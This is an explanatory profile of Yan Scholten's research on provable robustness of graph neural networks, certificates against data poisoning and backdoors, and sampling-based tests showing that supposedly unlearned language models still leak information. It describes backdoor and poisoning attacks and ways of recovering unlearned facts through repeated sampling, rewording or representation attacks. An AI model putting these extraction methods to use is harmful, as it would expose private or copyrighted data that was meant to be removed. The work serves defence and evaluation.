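# Yan Scholten: career and research on machine learning robustness and language model unlearning

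## Education, the Munich research group and the basic ideas (2015 to 2026)

Yan Scholten is a machine learning researcher who studies how models behave when someone tries to make them fail, and how to prove limits on how badly they can fail. Scholten's early papers give mathematical guarantees for graph neural networks, models that make predictions about the nodes of a network. Since 2024, much of Scholten's work has examined how to remove information from large language models and how to tell whether a model still reveals it afterwards. Scholten is a doctoral student at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), supervised by Stephan Günnemann. The latest available information is from late July 2026, when TUM still listed Scholten as a current member of Günnemann's group.

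Scholten describes the general aim as making machine learning "more safe, reliable, and aligned with human values". An older version of the Technical University of Munich profile, *Yan Scholten*, listed only robust machine learning and machine learning on graphs as interests. The current version adds unlearning and alignment (making models act as people intend).

### From Paderborn to Munich

Scholten studied computer science with a minor in mathematics at Paderborn University from 2015 to 2019 and earned a bachelor's degree with distinction. Scholten entered the faculty's elite programme in 2017, worked as a research assistant from October 2017 to April 2018, and spent May to July 2018 at the University of Western Ontario in Canada. The German Academic Exchange Service (DAAD) awarded Scholten a RISE Worldwide scholarship in 2018. Scholten also twice held a Deutschlandstipendium, a German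 merit scholarship, from the foundation Studienfonds OWL in 2018 and from TUM in 2019.

Scholten's 2019 bachelor's thesis is titled *Towards a Large-Scale Causality Graph*. A causality graph is a network of things or events, with arrows from claimed causes to claimed effects, for example from "smoking" to "lung cancer". Heindorf, Scholten and colleagues (2020) published such a graph in *CauseNet*. This paper very probably grew out of the thesis. It doesn't mention the thesis, but its subtitle, *Towards a Causality Graph Extracted from the Web*, nearly repeats the thesis title, and three of Scholten's four co-authors worked at Paderborn.

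Heindorf and colleagues started from eight well-known pairs of cause and effect, such as smoking and cancer, and searched Wikipedia for sentences containing both members of a pair. They derived patterns such as "A leads to B" from the grammar of those sentences, used the patterns to find new pairs, and repeated the cycle once. This gave them 53 patterns, which they ran over a crawl of about 733 million English web pages from 2012. They also took relations from Wikipedia's lists and fact boxes. The graph holds 11.6 million causal relations between 12.2 million concepts. Freebase, the largest of the older knowledge bases in their comparison, held about 129,000 causal relations.

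The team checked random samples by hand and estimated that the software had extracted about 83 percent of the relations correctly. A smaller version, restricted largely to relations that at least two different patterns had found, has about 198,000 relations, 96 percent of them correctly extracted. These percentages measure only how accurately the software extracted relations from its sources, and the sources were sometimes wrong. The graph includes, for example, the false claim that vaccination causes autism. To test the graph's coverage, the team took 2,169 yes-or-no questions about causes from Bing search logs. The graph contained the relation in 487 of the 1,829 cases where the right answer was yes, and in 53 of the 340 where it was no. Two general knowledge bases, DBpedia and Wikidata, contained only 11 and 10 of the true relations. The Paderborn Center for Parallel Computing supplied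 the computing time.

Scholten moved to TUM in 2019 for a master's degree in informatics, finished it with high distinction in 2022 and began doctoral study the same year. Scholten continued to work on graphs, now studying how far an attacker could mislead a model that works on them. The master's thesis, *Interception Smoothing: Gray-box Certificates for Graph Neural Networks*, shares its topic and most of its title with the first paper of the doctoral years. That paper, *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2022), appeared at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. In 2023 the Konrad Zuse School of Excellence in Reliable AI, a graduate school that the DAAD supports, admitted Scholten, and in 2025 NeurIPS named Scholten a top reviewer.

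Scholten visited Carnegie Mellon University in the United States from May to July 2025, and was a research intern with the Machine Intelligence team at Microsoft Research in Cambridge, England, from March to June 2026. Scholten's profile lists neither a host for the visit nor a project for the internship. According to Microsoft Research's *Machine Intelligence* page, the team aims to make the factual knowledge in a language model traceable and editable, which is close to Scholten's work on unlearning, but it also works on reasoning, efficiency and other ways of generating text. The job advertisement, Microsoft's *Research Intern in Machine Learning, Machine Intelligence* (2025), offered doctoral students 12-week internships across several areas, so it is unclear what Scholten worked on.

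### Günnemann's group and the collaborators

Günnemann received a doctorate from RWTH Aachen University in 2012, worked at Carnegie Mellon until 2015 and has been a professor at TUM since 2016, according to TUM's Institute for Advanced Study. Günnemann leads the Data Analytics and Machine Learning Group, whose research areas include robustness, graphs, data that change over time, uncertainty and efficiency.

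By the time Scholten arrived, the Technical University of Munich group had published work on both attacks and provable defences for graph neural networks. A 2018 paper on attacks by Daniel Zügner, Amir Akbarnejad and Günnemann won a best research paper award at the KDD conference. Two papers on provable defences followed in 2019, one by Zügner and Günnemann and the other by Aleksandar Bojchevski and Günnemann. Bojchevski then worked with Johannes Klicpera and Günnemann on randomized smoothing for graphs and images (2020), the technique on which Scholten's first certificates build. Bojchevski had left for the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security by the time of the 2022 paper, but he co-authored it and one of Scholten's 2023 papers.

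Jan Schuchardt, a fellow doctoral student, wrote a master's thesis in 2020 on certificates that cover many predictions at once. Schuchardt and Scholten wrote three papers together in 2022 and 2023, all on provable robustness.

Scholten's turn to language models coincided with the arrival of Leo Schwinn, who joined the group as a postdoctoral researcher in November 2023 after a doctorate at the University of Erlangen-Nürnberg. Schwinn was then about to present work on attacks and defences in large language models at a NeurIPS workshop, and is a co-author of all of Scholten's main papers on language models. One of these, *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025), proposes to unlearn by training a model on selected answers of its own. Its second author, Sophie Xhonneux of Mila, the AI institute in Montreal where Schwinn had once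 been an intern, had earlier studied how to train language models to withstand attacks.

### Perturbations, certificates and random votes

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a model's input or training data designed to make the model fail. Suppose a program correctly recognises a stop sign in a photograph. An attacker changes the brightness of many pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the program reports a speed limit sign instead. Random changes of the same size would usually do no harm, but the attacker searches a vast number of combinations for one that moves the image across the model's boundary between two labels.

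Testing a model against known attacks reveals some weaknesses, but a model that withstands them may still fail against a new one. A robustness certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated limit changes the prediction. For a very simple model, the proof can be done by hand. For example, suppose a rule approves a loan when income minus debt exceeds 20,000 euros, and an applicant has an income of 50,000 and a debt of 10,000. The difference is 40,000. If an attacker can falsify each figure by at most 5,000, the difference can fall only to 30,000, so the approval is certified. If the limit is 10,000 per figure, the difference can fall to exactly 20,000, which is too low for approval, so the certificate fails. A neural network combines its inputs through many layers of nonlinear arithmetic, and direct calculation soon becomes impractical for large networks.

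Graph neural networks (GNNs) add another difficulty, because a prediction about one node also depends on data from other nodes. In each layer of a GNN, every node receives messages from its neighbours and combines them with its own data. After two layers, a node's prediction also depends on its neighbours' neighbours. For example, a one-layer GNN might average a node's value with those of its neighbours and label the node "genuine" if the result is positive. If the node has the value 1 and its two neighbours have the values 0 and 0.5, the average is 0.5 and the GNN labels the node "genuine". An attacker who controls the first neighbour can change its value from 0 to −3, which lowers the average to −0.5 and flips the label, even though the node's own value is still 1.

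Randomized smoothing makes certificates possible for complicated models by having the model classify many randomly altered copies of an input and taking the majority vote as the final answer. Images are often altered by adding random noise to every pixel, and graphs can be altered by hiding the data of randomly chosen nodes. If each node is hidden in 80 percent of the copies, an attacker who changes the data of one node can't affect those copies, and so can change at most 20 percent of the votes. If the leading label has 75 percent of the votes and the runner-up has 20, the attack can at worst shift the result to 55 against 40, and the leading label still wins.

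The proof does not depend on what happens inside the model. However, a model that receives only a fifth of the nodes' data will often be less accurate, and the guarantee weakens quickly as more nodes are attacked. With two nodes under attack, both are hidden in only 64 percent of the copies, so the attacker may change 36 percent of the votes and the guarantee in this example no longer holds.

In the example, the vote shares were known. In practice, there are too many possible copies to classify them all, so researchers estimate the shares from a sample. Scholten faces the same problem in his work on language models.

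### Sampling, unlearning and confidence bounds

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, which gives one fixed answer per prompt. Sampling draws the token at random according to the probabilities, so the answer can differ between runs. Suppose a model has to name a person's birthplace and gives "unknown" a probability of 90 percent, "Lisbon" 5 percent and other cities the rest. Greedy decoding returns "unknown" every time, while sampling returns "Lisbon" in about one answer out of twenty.

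Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds or reveals chosen information, without training it again from scratch. The need arises from privacy and copyright law, and retraining a large model for every request costs too much. Developers typically use two sets of examples, a forget set and a retain set. The forget set might contain questions about a private person's birthplace, and the retain set questions about the capital of Canada. The model should stop answering the first kind of question and answer the second as well as before.

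Scholten and colleagues distinguish exact unlearning, after which a model behaves as if it had never seen the data, from empirical methods with more modest goals. Their goal is to remove information from a model's answers. This is easier to test than removal from the model's internal parameters, but it is also a weaker claim.

If "Lisbon" is the fact to be unlearned, the model in the example would pass a test with greedy decoding, but a user who asked it a hundred times would see the city at least once with a probability of more than 99 percent. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) start from the mismatch between most evaluations, which used greedy decoding, and most applications, which sample. They therefore consider the probability *p* that the next answer leaks the information. There are far too many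 possible answers to calculate *p* directly, so one has to estimate it by asking the model repeatedly and counting the answers that leak.

A hundred answers without a leak do not show that the leak probability *p* is zero, since a model that leaks once in two hundred answers would produce this result about 60 percent of the time. The Clopper-Pearson bound, which the statisticians Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934, is the largest *p* at which so few leaks would still be plausible. The chance of *n* independent answers without a leak is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to a small error probability α and solving for *p* gives the upper bound 1 − α^(1/*n*). For *n* = 100 and α = 0.05, the bound is about 3 percent. One leak in the hundred answers raises it to about 4.7 percent. For *k* leaks, the bound is the 1 − α quantile of a beta distribution with parameters *k* + 1 and *n*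 − *k*.

The method assumes only that the model's answers are independent draws from the same distribution, so it suits systems too complex to analyse from within. Scholten used it in both periods. In the 2022 work on graphs, Scholten and colleagues used Clopper-Pearson intervals to put a lower bound on the winning label's share of the votes and an upper bound on the runner-up's, and had the classifier abstain when the two were too close.

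For language models, the bound holds only for one prompt and one way of sampling. It also requires a reliable judge of what counts as a leak, and Scholten and colleagues assume a perfect one in their formal treatment. With an error probability α of 0.05, up to one such test in twenty may give a bound that is too low. Showing with 95% confidence that a model leaks less than once in a million answers would take about three million answers without a single leak.

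## Guarantees for graph neural networks and other classifiers (2022 to 2026)

Scholten's first certificates concern an attacker who controls whole nodes of a graph. In a social network, the attacker might own a few accounts and write anything in their profiles to change the label that a trained GNN gives to someone else's account. Earlier certificates for GNNs fit this attack poorly because they assumed a limit on how many single attributes an attacker could change across the graph. In Cora-ML, a standard test graph of 2,810 research papers and the citations between them, every node has 2,879 attributes, so such a certificate would have to allow for 2,879 changes to cover one node the attacker controls.

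### Intercepting messages

A captured node can influence the classification of a target node only if one of its messages reaches the target. In the 2022 paper, Scholten and colleagues therefore use randomized smoothing to intercept messages. In each random copy of the graph, they delete each edge with probability *p_d* and, independently, hide all of each node's attributes with probability *p_a*.

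Let Δ be the probability that at least one message from a captured node reaches the target. Scholten and colleagues pessimistically assume that a single such message lets the attacker choose the label. The attacker can then move at most a share Δ of the votes from the leading label to the runner-up, so the leading label is safe if it leads by more than 2Δ.

If the only path from the attacker to the target has ℓ edges, then Δ = (1 − *p_d*)^ℓ × (1 − *p_a*), because every edge on the path must survive and the attacker's node must stay visible. For example, let *p_d* = 0.3 and *p_a* = 0.5, and let the two leading labels have 80 and 20 percent of the votes, a lead of 0.6. For an attacker one edge away, Δ = 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, so there is no guarantee because the lead would have to exceed 2Δ = 0.7. For an attacker two edges away, Δ = 0.49 × 0.5 = 0.245, so the label is guaranteed not to change because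 the lead exceeds 2Δ = 0.49.

More paths help the attacker. With two separate two-edge paths, Δ rises to about 0.37 and the guarantee disappears. It also disappears with two attackers, each two edges away on its own path, because the chance that at least one reaches the target is about 0.43. The example leaves out an attack on the target node itself. A node's own attributes need no edge to reach it, so Δ would be 1 − *p_a* = 0.5, and the guarantee would need a lead above 1, which is impossible.

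The method gives stronger guarantees than a "black-box" certificate, which treats the model as an unknown function, because it uses distance in the graph. It also avoids the main drawback of "white-box" proofs, which must be derived again for every new design because they rely on one model's exact formulas. Scholten and colleagues call the method "gray-box" because it requires only that the model pass messages along edges.

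They tested it on three citation graphs, Cora-ML, Citeseer (2,110 nodes) and PubMed (19,717 nodes), keeping the test nodes out of training. On Cora-ML, with *p_d* = 0.31 and *p_a* = 0.794, the majority vote labelled 79 percent of test nodes correctly. This version gave the model the target's own attributes unaltered, which improves accuracy but removes any guarantee against an attack on the target. Against attackers two edges away, combining edge deletion with hiding nodes gave the best combinations of accuracy and robustness on Cora-ML and Citeseer, while deleting edges alone did best on PubMed.

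Pruning the graph beforehand also helped, because it left fewer paths to each target. Cutting Cora-ML from 15,962 to 14,606 directed edges made clearly more predictions certifiable and kept accuracy at 80 percent. This works only if the attacker can't interfere with the pruning.

The method is also fast. On Cora-ML, about 2,000 random copies were enough, which took 17 seconds plus 8 seconds of preparation. The 2020 method by Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann used a million copies and took up to 25 minutes. The saving in computation is probably related to a weakness of the method. Once Δ reaches 0.5, no certificate is possible, regardless of how well the model performs or how many copies are drawn. If *p_a* is 0.85 and all edges stay in place, this happens at the fifth captured node.

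The guarantee also requires knowing the graph's edges. An attacker who can insert edges can create any number of new paths to the target, and the 2022 certificates don't cover such attacks.

### Noise on part of an input

Adding a little noise to the whole input preserves more information than hiding nodes, but it disturbs every node or pixel even if the attacker can change only a few. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023) combines the two approaches. The method selects each pixel or node with probability *s* and adds noise only to those selected. The attacker may change at most *r* pixels or nodes, and the total size of the change is also limited.

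Suppose *s* = 0.9, the attacker can change one pixel, and the correct label wins 91 percent of the votes. The altered pixel receives no noise in 10 percent of the copies, and the proof counts all those votes as lost. In the worst case they were all correct, which leaves correct votes from 81 percent of all copies, or 90 percent of the remaining copies. The altered pixel does receive noise in these remaining copies, so an existing certificate for noise applies. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the change has size 0.35, that certificate shows that the correct share of their votes can't fall below about 72 percent. Since 72 percent of 90 percent is about 65 percent, the correct label keeps its majority.

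If the method hid the selected pixels instead, the same votes would give a better bound of 81 percent. But a classifier given only a tenth of an image is unlikely to assign 91 percent of the votes to one class.

In general, the chance that at least one altered part receives no noise is Δ = 1 − *s*^*r*. The proof must separate the copies in which this happens from the rest, so Scholten and colleagues attach a marker to each pixel or node that records whether it received noise. They can then use any existing certificate that adds noise independently to each number, with almost no extra computation.

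The experiments used Cora-ML and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. On Cora-ML, the attacker could delete up to 40 attributes of one node, and on CIFAR-10, the attacker could change three pixels by a total of 0.35. In both cases, adding noise to the whole input gave higher accuracy but fewer certified predictions than hiding parts of it. Selective noise produced combinations of accuracy and certified predictions that neither older method reached. Its advantage was greatest when the attacker could change a few parts strongly, and it vanishes when the attacker can reach every part.

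The guarantees cover only a few altered parts (*r*), because *s*^*r* must stay above one half. Among the best settings were *s* = 0.85 for CIFAR-10, which can certify at most four altered pixels out of an image's 1,024, and *s* = 0.81 for Cora-ML, which can certify at most three altered nodes.

### Inputs with symmetries

For some data, the size of a numerical change is a poor measure of how much the underlying object has changed. Renumbering the nodes of a graph can alter most entries in the table that lists its edges, yet the graph stays the same. If a model predicts the forces on a molecule's atoms, rotating the molecule should rotate the predicted forces with it, rather than leave them unchanged.

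*Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann, 2023) proposes a definition of robustness for tasks with symmetries. Under this definition, an input may be changed slightly and then transformed by any symmetry of the task, such as a rotation. The original prediction is robust if the prediction for the new input, once the transformation is undone, always stays close to it.

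Checking this directly can be very hard because it requires searching over every rotation or renumbering. The paper proves that ordinary robustness is enough, without this search, if the model has the same symmetries as the task, so that rotating its input always rotates its output. Many existing certificates for GNNs therefore cover more than originally stated, since a proof of robustness to a few changed edges also holds when the attacker renumbers all the nodes.

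Randomized smoothing can destroy a model's symmetry, so Schuchardt and colleagues worked out which kinds of noise and voting preserve it. They certified a model of molecular forces on eight datasets. The largest possible changes in its predictions were on average 2 to 13 times smaller than its test errors. The noise had a standard deviation of one femtometre, a hundred-thousandth of an ångström, so these results apply to tiny shifts in the atoms' positions. The approach requires knowing the task's symmetries in advance, and for some tasks, including image recognition, models without built-in symmetry can be more accurate.

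### Prediction sets and poisoned data

All the certificates described so far protect a trained model. Data poisoning attacks the training data. In *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, Scholten and Günnemann (2024) study how poisoning affects conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible labels instead of one. Scholten's website lists the paper as a spotlight at ICLR 2025.

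A conformal prediction set is a set of labels guaranteed to contain the correct one at a chosen rate, for example for 90 percent of new inputs on average. To choose which labels to include, developers set aside some labelled examples for calibration. Suppose there are 99, and the model scores the correct label of each. The tenth-lowest score becomes the threshold, and the set for a new input contains every label that scores at least as high. If the new input comes from the same source as the calibration examples, the score of its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it falls below the threshold at most 10 percent of the time.

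An attacker can break this guarantee by deleting the ten lowest-scoring calibration examples. The threshold, recomputed from the remaining 89, rises to what was the nineteenth-lowest score, and the sets then contain the correct label only about 81 percent of the time. Mislabelled examples can instead lower the threshold, which adds many wrong labels to the sets.

Poisoned training data does not necessarily break the average coverage guarantee, because calibration is done on the trained model and accounts for any errors the poisoning caused. But poisoning can still change individual prediction sets, and an attacker who knows the calibration examples could make the model perform unusually well on them.

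To limit the influence of each example, Scholten and Günnemann split the training data into separate parts, train a model on each, and score a label by the share of models that vote for it. They also split the calibration data and compute a prediction set from each part. A label enters the final set if enough of these sets contain it. Each poisoned example can affect only one part, so it is possible to count how many votes an attacker controls.

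With 22 calibration parts and a 90 percent guarantee, a label must appear in at least 18 of the 22 sets to be kept. If the attacker poisons four examples, a label that appears in all 22 sets is safe because at least 18 still contain it, but if the attacker poisons five, no label is guaranteed to stay.

The experiments on CIFAR-10 gave these results:

| Poisoned data | Parts | Poisoned examples | Sets that provably lose no label | Average set size |
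|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 22 | 4 | over 93% | 0.94 |
| Training | 100 | 4 | over 34% | 3.18 |
| Both | 100 training, 40 calibration | 3 of each | over 31% | 3.41 |

On clean data, the sets contained the correct label in 90 to 92 percent of cases, as guaranteed. In the calibration experiment, over 87 percent of sets were also safe against added labels when the attacker poisoned 15 examples. The 93 percent figure includes empty sets, which have no labels to remove. At least 6 percent of the sets were empty, since the average size was 0.94.

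Poisoned training data is the harder problem. Each model is trained on a hundredth of the images, the sets more than triple in size, and about a third of them carry a guarantee against removal. Scholten and Günnemann expect the loss of accuracy to be a particular problem on larger datasets such as ImageNet. The guarantee concerns stability, so a set that omits the correct label on clean data may continue to omit it.

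### Poisoned graphs and backdoors

Dividing the data works much less well for graphs, as *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows. Scholten contributed equally with the paper's first two authors. In the experiments, Cora-ML has 843 training labels, so dividing them into 80 parts leaves about ten in each. A vote among 80 models trained on these parts is right only about 40 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for one model trained on all the data. Dividing the edges is no better, because with more than 50 parts, hardly any edges remain in each.

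They fill in the missing data within each part. They spread the known labels to neighbouring nodes, train a GNN on the result, and add its most confident predictions as further labels. They replace missing edges by connecting nodes that a first model places in the same class. The parts stay separate, so a poisoned label or an inserted edge still affects only one vote.

This raised accuracy to around 80 percent for the certificates against poisoned labels and 76 percent for those against poisoned edges. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because a network that ignores edges is immune to poisoned edges and reached 68 to 74 percent on the four main datasets. On the smaller graphs, the certificates against both attacks at once were hardly usable even for one poisoned label or edge. Gosch and colleagues also assume that connected nodes usually belong to the same class, and their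 method for adding edges requires too much computation for a graph of 169,000 nodes.

A backdoor attack combines poisoned training data with a change to the input at test time. For example, an attacker might add images with a small sticker and a false label to the training data, then put the same sticker on a real object. In May 2026, Aman Saxena, Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann presented certificates against such joint changes. The certificates use differential privacy, a property of randomized training under which adding or removing one example barely changes the probabilities of the possible resulting models. The group used existing numerical tools from privacy research, which add up the effects of many different random steps, to account for noise during training and at test time in one calculation.

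The simplest case resembles message interception. Suppose there are 100 models, each trained on its own part of the data, and an attacker poisons ten examples. This affects at most ten models, which count as lost. The others must withstand the change to the test input, which adding noise at test time can guarantee. The group also certified training in which every step uses a random batch of examples and adds noise to the update. On the image collections MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, their analysis certified more predictions against poisoning than earlier analyses of such training, and it also gave certificates against joint attacks on training data and test inputs. The method requires training many models to estimate the votes, and its guarantees weaken as training goes on.

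Rose and Oprea (October 2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, credit this work with making it efficient to analyse procedures with many random steps. Their framework lets a user set separate limits on the number of poisoned examples, the size of the changes to their features and labels, and the change at test time. It covers altered examples but not inserted or deleted ones, which the work led by Saxena covers.

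Certificates can describe increasingly realistic attackers, but they still tolerate only a small amount of poisoning. Gosch and colleagues cite a 2021 method by Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi as a significant result for images. The method uses 1,000 separately trained models and correctly classifies half of the CIFAR-10 test images with a guarantee against 392 false labels, less than one percent of the 50,000 training images.

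## Testing language models by sampling many answers (2024 to 2026)

In October 2024, Scholten and colleagues applied the statistics of the graph certificates to language models. In a paper on unlearning and alignment, they proposed testing a model on many sampled answers instead of one greedy answer, which can miss leaks that sampling reveals. ICLR selected the paper for an oral presentation in 2025.

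### From sampled answers to a bound

The tester sends the model one prompt, samples *n* answers and gives each a score between 0 (no leak) and 1 (complete leak). A formula then turns the scores into a bound that holds with a chosen confidence. The experiments mostly used 1,024 answers and 99 percent confidence.

If every score is either 0 or 1, the formula is the Clopper-Pearson bound. With no leak in 1,024 answers, it gives 1 − 0.01^(1/1024), or about 0.45 percent. The model may still leak in about one answer out of 220. At that rate, a service that answered the question a million times would leak about 4,500 times.

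Some answers reveal only part of a secret, so each answer is scored by how much it reveals. Scholten and colleagues compute an upper bound on the probability that the next answer scores above a threshold *x*. They take the share of sampled answers that score above *x* and add a margin, ε = √(ln(1/α) / (2*n*)), where *n* is the number of sampled answers and α is the error probability. The margin comes from the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how much the distribution in a sample is likely to differ from the true one.

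For 1,024 answers and α = 0.01, the margin is about 0.047. If 5 percent of the sampled answers score above 0.5, the true probability of such a score is at most about 9.7 percent. If none do, the bound is 4.7 percent, about ten times the binary bound. The guarantee covers all thresholds at once, so the tester can choose *x* after seeing the results. A tester who fixes one threshold in advance can count every answer above it as a leak and use the tighter binary bound. Cutting the margin to 0.01 would take about 23,000 answers.

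The same inequality also bounds the average score. For scores between 0 and 1, the average equals 1 minus the area under the cumulative distribution, the curve that gives the probability of a score of at most *x*. Lowering the sample's curve by the margin gives an upper bound on the average, and raising it gives a lower bound. The two bounds split the error probability, which increases the margin to about 0.051. A sample average of 0.20 then gives an upper bound of about 0.25.

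Scholten and colleagues use these results to bound the standard deviation, which measures how much the answers vary. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into short intervals and find each interval's largest possible squared distance from the average. They then combine these distances using the least favourable probabilities that the curve's margins allow.

For use during development, they also propose the expectation-deviation (ED) score, the sample mean plus two standard deviations. It is easy to compute but carries no guarantee, and it can miss rare, serious leaks. Suppose a model reveals a password in one answer out of a thousand and nothing in the others. The mean is 0.001 and the standard deviation about 0.032, so the ED score is only 0.064. A model that always gives the same harmless answer could score higher, at 0.2, if that answer shares a few words with the secret text.

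### Harry Potter, invented authors and harmful requests

In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) trained Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to forget the Harry Potter books. They found a few leaks and released the model so that others could look for more. According to *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023), the model could still answer, for example, that the spell "Accio" summons objects. Researchers therefore already knew that the model leaked, but not how often.

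Scholten and colleagues asked this model a set of questions and counted an answer as a leak if it contained the relevant keyword. With greedy decoding, the model appeared to have forgotten the books. With sampling, the binary bound exceeded 10 percent for 38 percent of the questions.

The bound is always higher than the measured rate, by an amount that depends on the sample size, so this result does not mean that the model leaked in more than 10 percent of its answers to those questions. With 40 answers per question, the bound would exceed 10 percent even if none of them leaked. Scholten and colleagues used 1,024 answers unless they stated otherwise, and they gave no other number for this experiment. At that size, the bound passes 10 percent when about 81 answers leak, or about 8 percent. A keyword can also appear by chance, and the experiment did not include a model that had never seen the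 books.

TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), a test that Pratyush Maini and colleagues published in January 2024, gives researchers more control over what a model has learned. It consists of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, so the model can't have read about them elsewhere, though it can still guess. The model first learns all the answers and then has to forget 1, 5 or 10 percent of them while remembering the rest. Scholten and colleagues ran this test on Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model from 2023.

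They scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that an answer and the correct text share in the same order, with gaps allowed. The score is a rough measure of leakage. If the correct text is "The author was born in Lisbon", the wrong answer "The author was born in Madrid" shares five of the six words and scores 0.83. The one-word answer "Lisbon" reveals the fact but scores much lower.

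The experiments compared four existing methods with a new one. Gradient ascent trains the model to make the forget set's answers less likely, and gradient difference does the same while also training on the retain set. RMU disrupts the model's internal representations of the forget set. Negative preference optimization (NPO) penalises the model for giving the forget set's answers a high probability compared with the model before unlearning. The new method adds two steps to NPO to make the answers more uniform. The results for forgetting 10 percent of the data were as follows, with lower scores meaning less overlap with the text to be forgotten:

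| Method | Greedy answer | Mean of sampled answers | Standard deviation | ED score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| Gradient difference | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.42 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| NPO | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| New method | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

For the four existing methods, sampled answers revealed slightly less on average than greedy ones. The extra risk comes entirely from the variation between answers, since some reveal more than the greedy answer does. This supports a weaker claim than the one in the preprint's abstract, where Scholten and colleagues wrote that "most if not all" of the supposedly unlearned information remained accessible. In the abstract on the ICLR website, they leave out this claim and say only that greedy tests falsely indicate success and that sampling gives a better picture.

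The framework also applies to harmful answers. Scholten and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to Phi-1.5, Vicuna-7B v1.5 (2023) and Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.3 (2024). Greedy answers understated the toxicity of all three models. These models are small and old by 2026 standards, so the gap may differ in current systems.

### Making the answers uniform

The new unlearning method uses entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads probability over the possible next tokens. If two tokens have a probability of 50 percent each, the entropy is 0.69. If one has 99 percent and the other 1 percent, it is about 0.06. Scholten and colleagues train the model to minimise the sum of three terms:

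NPO loss + λ_f × entropy on the forget set + λ_r × entropy on the retain set

The weight λ_f is positive, so training makes the answers to forget-set questions less varied. The weight λ_r is zero or slightly negative, and a negative value helps keep other answers varied.

The second step takes place during text generation and can lower the temperature, which controls how random sampling is. If the probability of the most likely token, averaged over the answer, exceeds 0.9, the system sets the temperature to 0, which amounts to greedy decoding. The model is much more confident on the forget set after the entropy training, so the rule should mainly affect those questions.

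The side effects in the experiments were small. With λ_f = 1 and no retain-set term, TOFU's score for the model's general usefulness fell from 0.503 to 0.492 when the model had to forget 10 percent of the data, and to 0.469 when it had to forget 5 percent. A negative λ_r made answers to unrelated questions more varied than they were with NPO alone.

None of this shows that the knowledge has left the model's weights. Entropy is low whenever a model is sure of its answer, right or wrong. If "Lisbon" were already the most likely answer, the entropy term would tend to make it more likely, and only the NPO loss would counteract this. The temperature rule does not change the weights, and anyone who runs the model on their own computer can turn it off. Schwinn and others had shown in early 2024 that attacks on a model's internal representation of a prompt can recover unlearned information, but the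 experiments with the entropy method did not include such attacks. The method therefore mainly protects against leaks through a service that the developer controls.

### Changing the wording

Scholten and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds hold only for fixed prompts, and they suggest studying small changes to the prompt in future work.

Cheng, Huang and Wang (2025) extended the framework in this direction in *A Fully Probabilistic Perspective on Large Language Model Unlearning*, published at the language technology conference EMNLP. They used NPO to make a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters forget some of the fictional authors in TOFU. The model gave a wrong name when they asked for the full name of an author born in Kuwait City in 1956, but the right one when they asked for the "complete name of the imaginary author".

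Cheng and colleagues use a language model to reword each question. They keep a rewording only if the unlearned model's answers to it have, on average, at least as high a probability as its answers to the original question. They chose this filter because confident answers tended to leak more. For most TOFU questions, the correlation between confidence and the bound on average leakage was between 0.6 and 0.8. After filtering, they sample several answers to each remaining version and compute the earlier metrics from all the scores together.

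On the Harry Potter questions, this revealed cases with a leakage score above 0.6 that sampling with the original wording had not identified as high-risk. On TOFU, with 5 percent of the data to forget, six existing methods had ED scores between 0.28 and 0.39 for the Llama 2 model, while Cheng and colleagues' method scored 0.15. Their method trains the model to move its internal representation of a forgotten question away from those of the original question and its rewordings, and towards random values. They did not include the entropy method in the comparison.

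Because the filter favours risky wordings, the results do not show how often ordinary users would cause a leak. The guarantee is also harder to interpret, because a thousand answers to ten rewordings reveal a lot about those ten but are not a thousand independent draws from all the ways of asking the question. Sampling several answers for every rewording also takes more computation.

### Asking the same question up to 128 times

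In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when someone repeats a question in the same words. They found that "almost all" existing unlearning methods fail to make a model truly forget, and presented the paper as a poster at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026.

Leak@k is the expected score of the most revealing of *k* answers. If scores are 0 or 1, it is the probability that at least one of the *k* answers leaks. The team sampled 200 answers per question and averaged the highest score over all possible selections of *k* answers from the 200. If one of the 200 leaks, leak@1 is 0.5 percent and leak@128 is 128/200, or 64 percent.

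Reisizadeh and colleagues object that the 2024 framework measures leakage per answer and does not show how the risk grows with repetition. This is fair for the mean and the ED score, but the binary bound is easy to convert into a bound for several answers. If one answer leaks with probability *p*, at least one of *k* answers leaks with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The bound of 0.45 percent per answer, obtained after 1,024 answers without a leak, becomes a bound of about 44 percent on the chance of at least one leak in 128 answers.

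Averages can also mislead. With NPO on TOFU, 19 percent of greedy answers leaked, compared with 20.5 percent of sampled ones. The difference was small because two larger changes nearly cancelled out. Questions with a safe greedy answer leaked in 10.7 percent of samples, while those with a leaking greedy answer leaked in only 62.4 percent.

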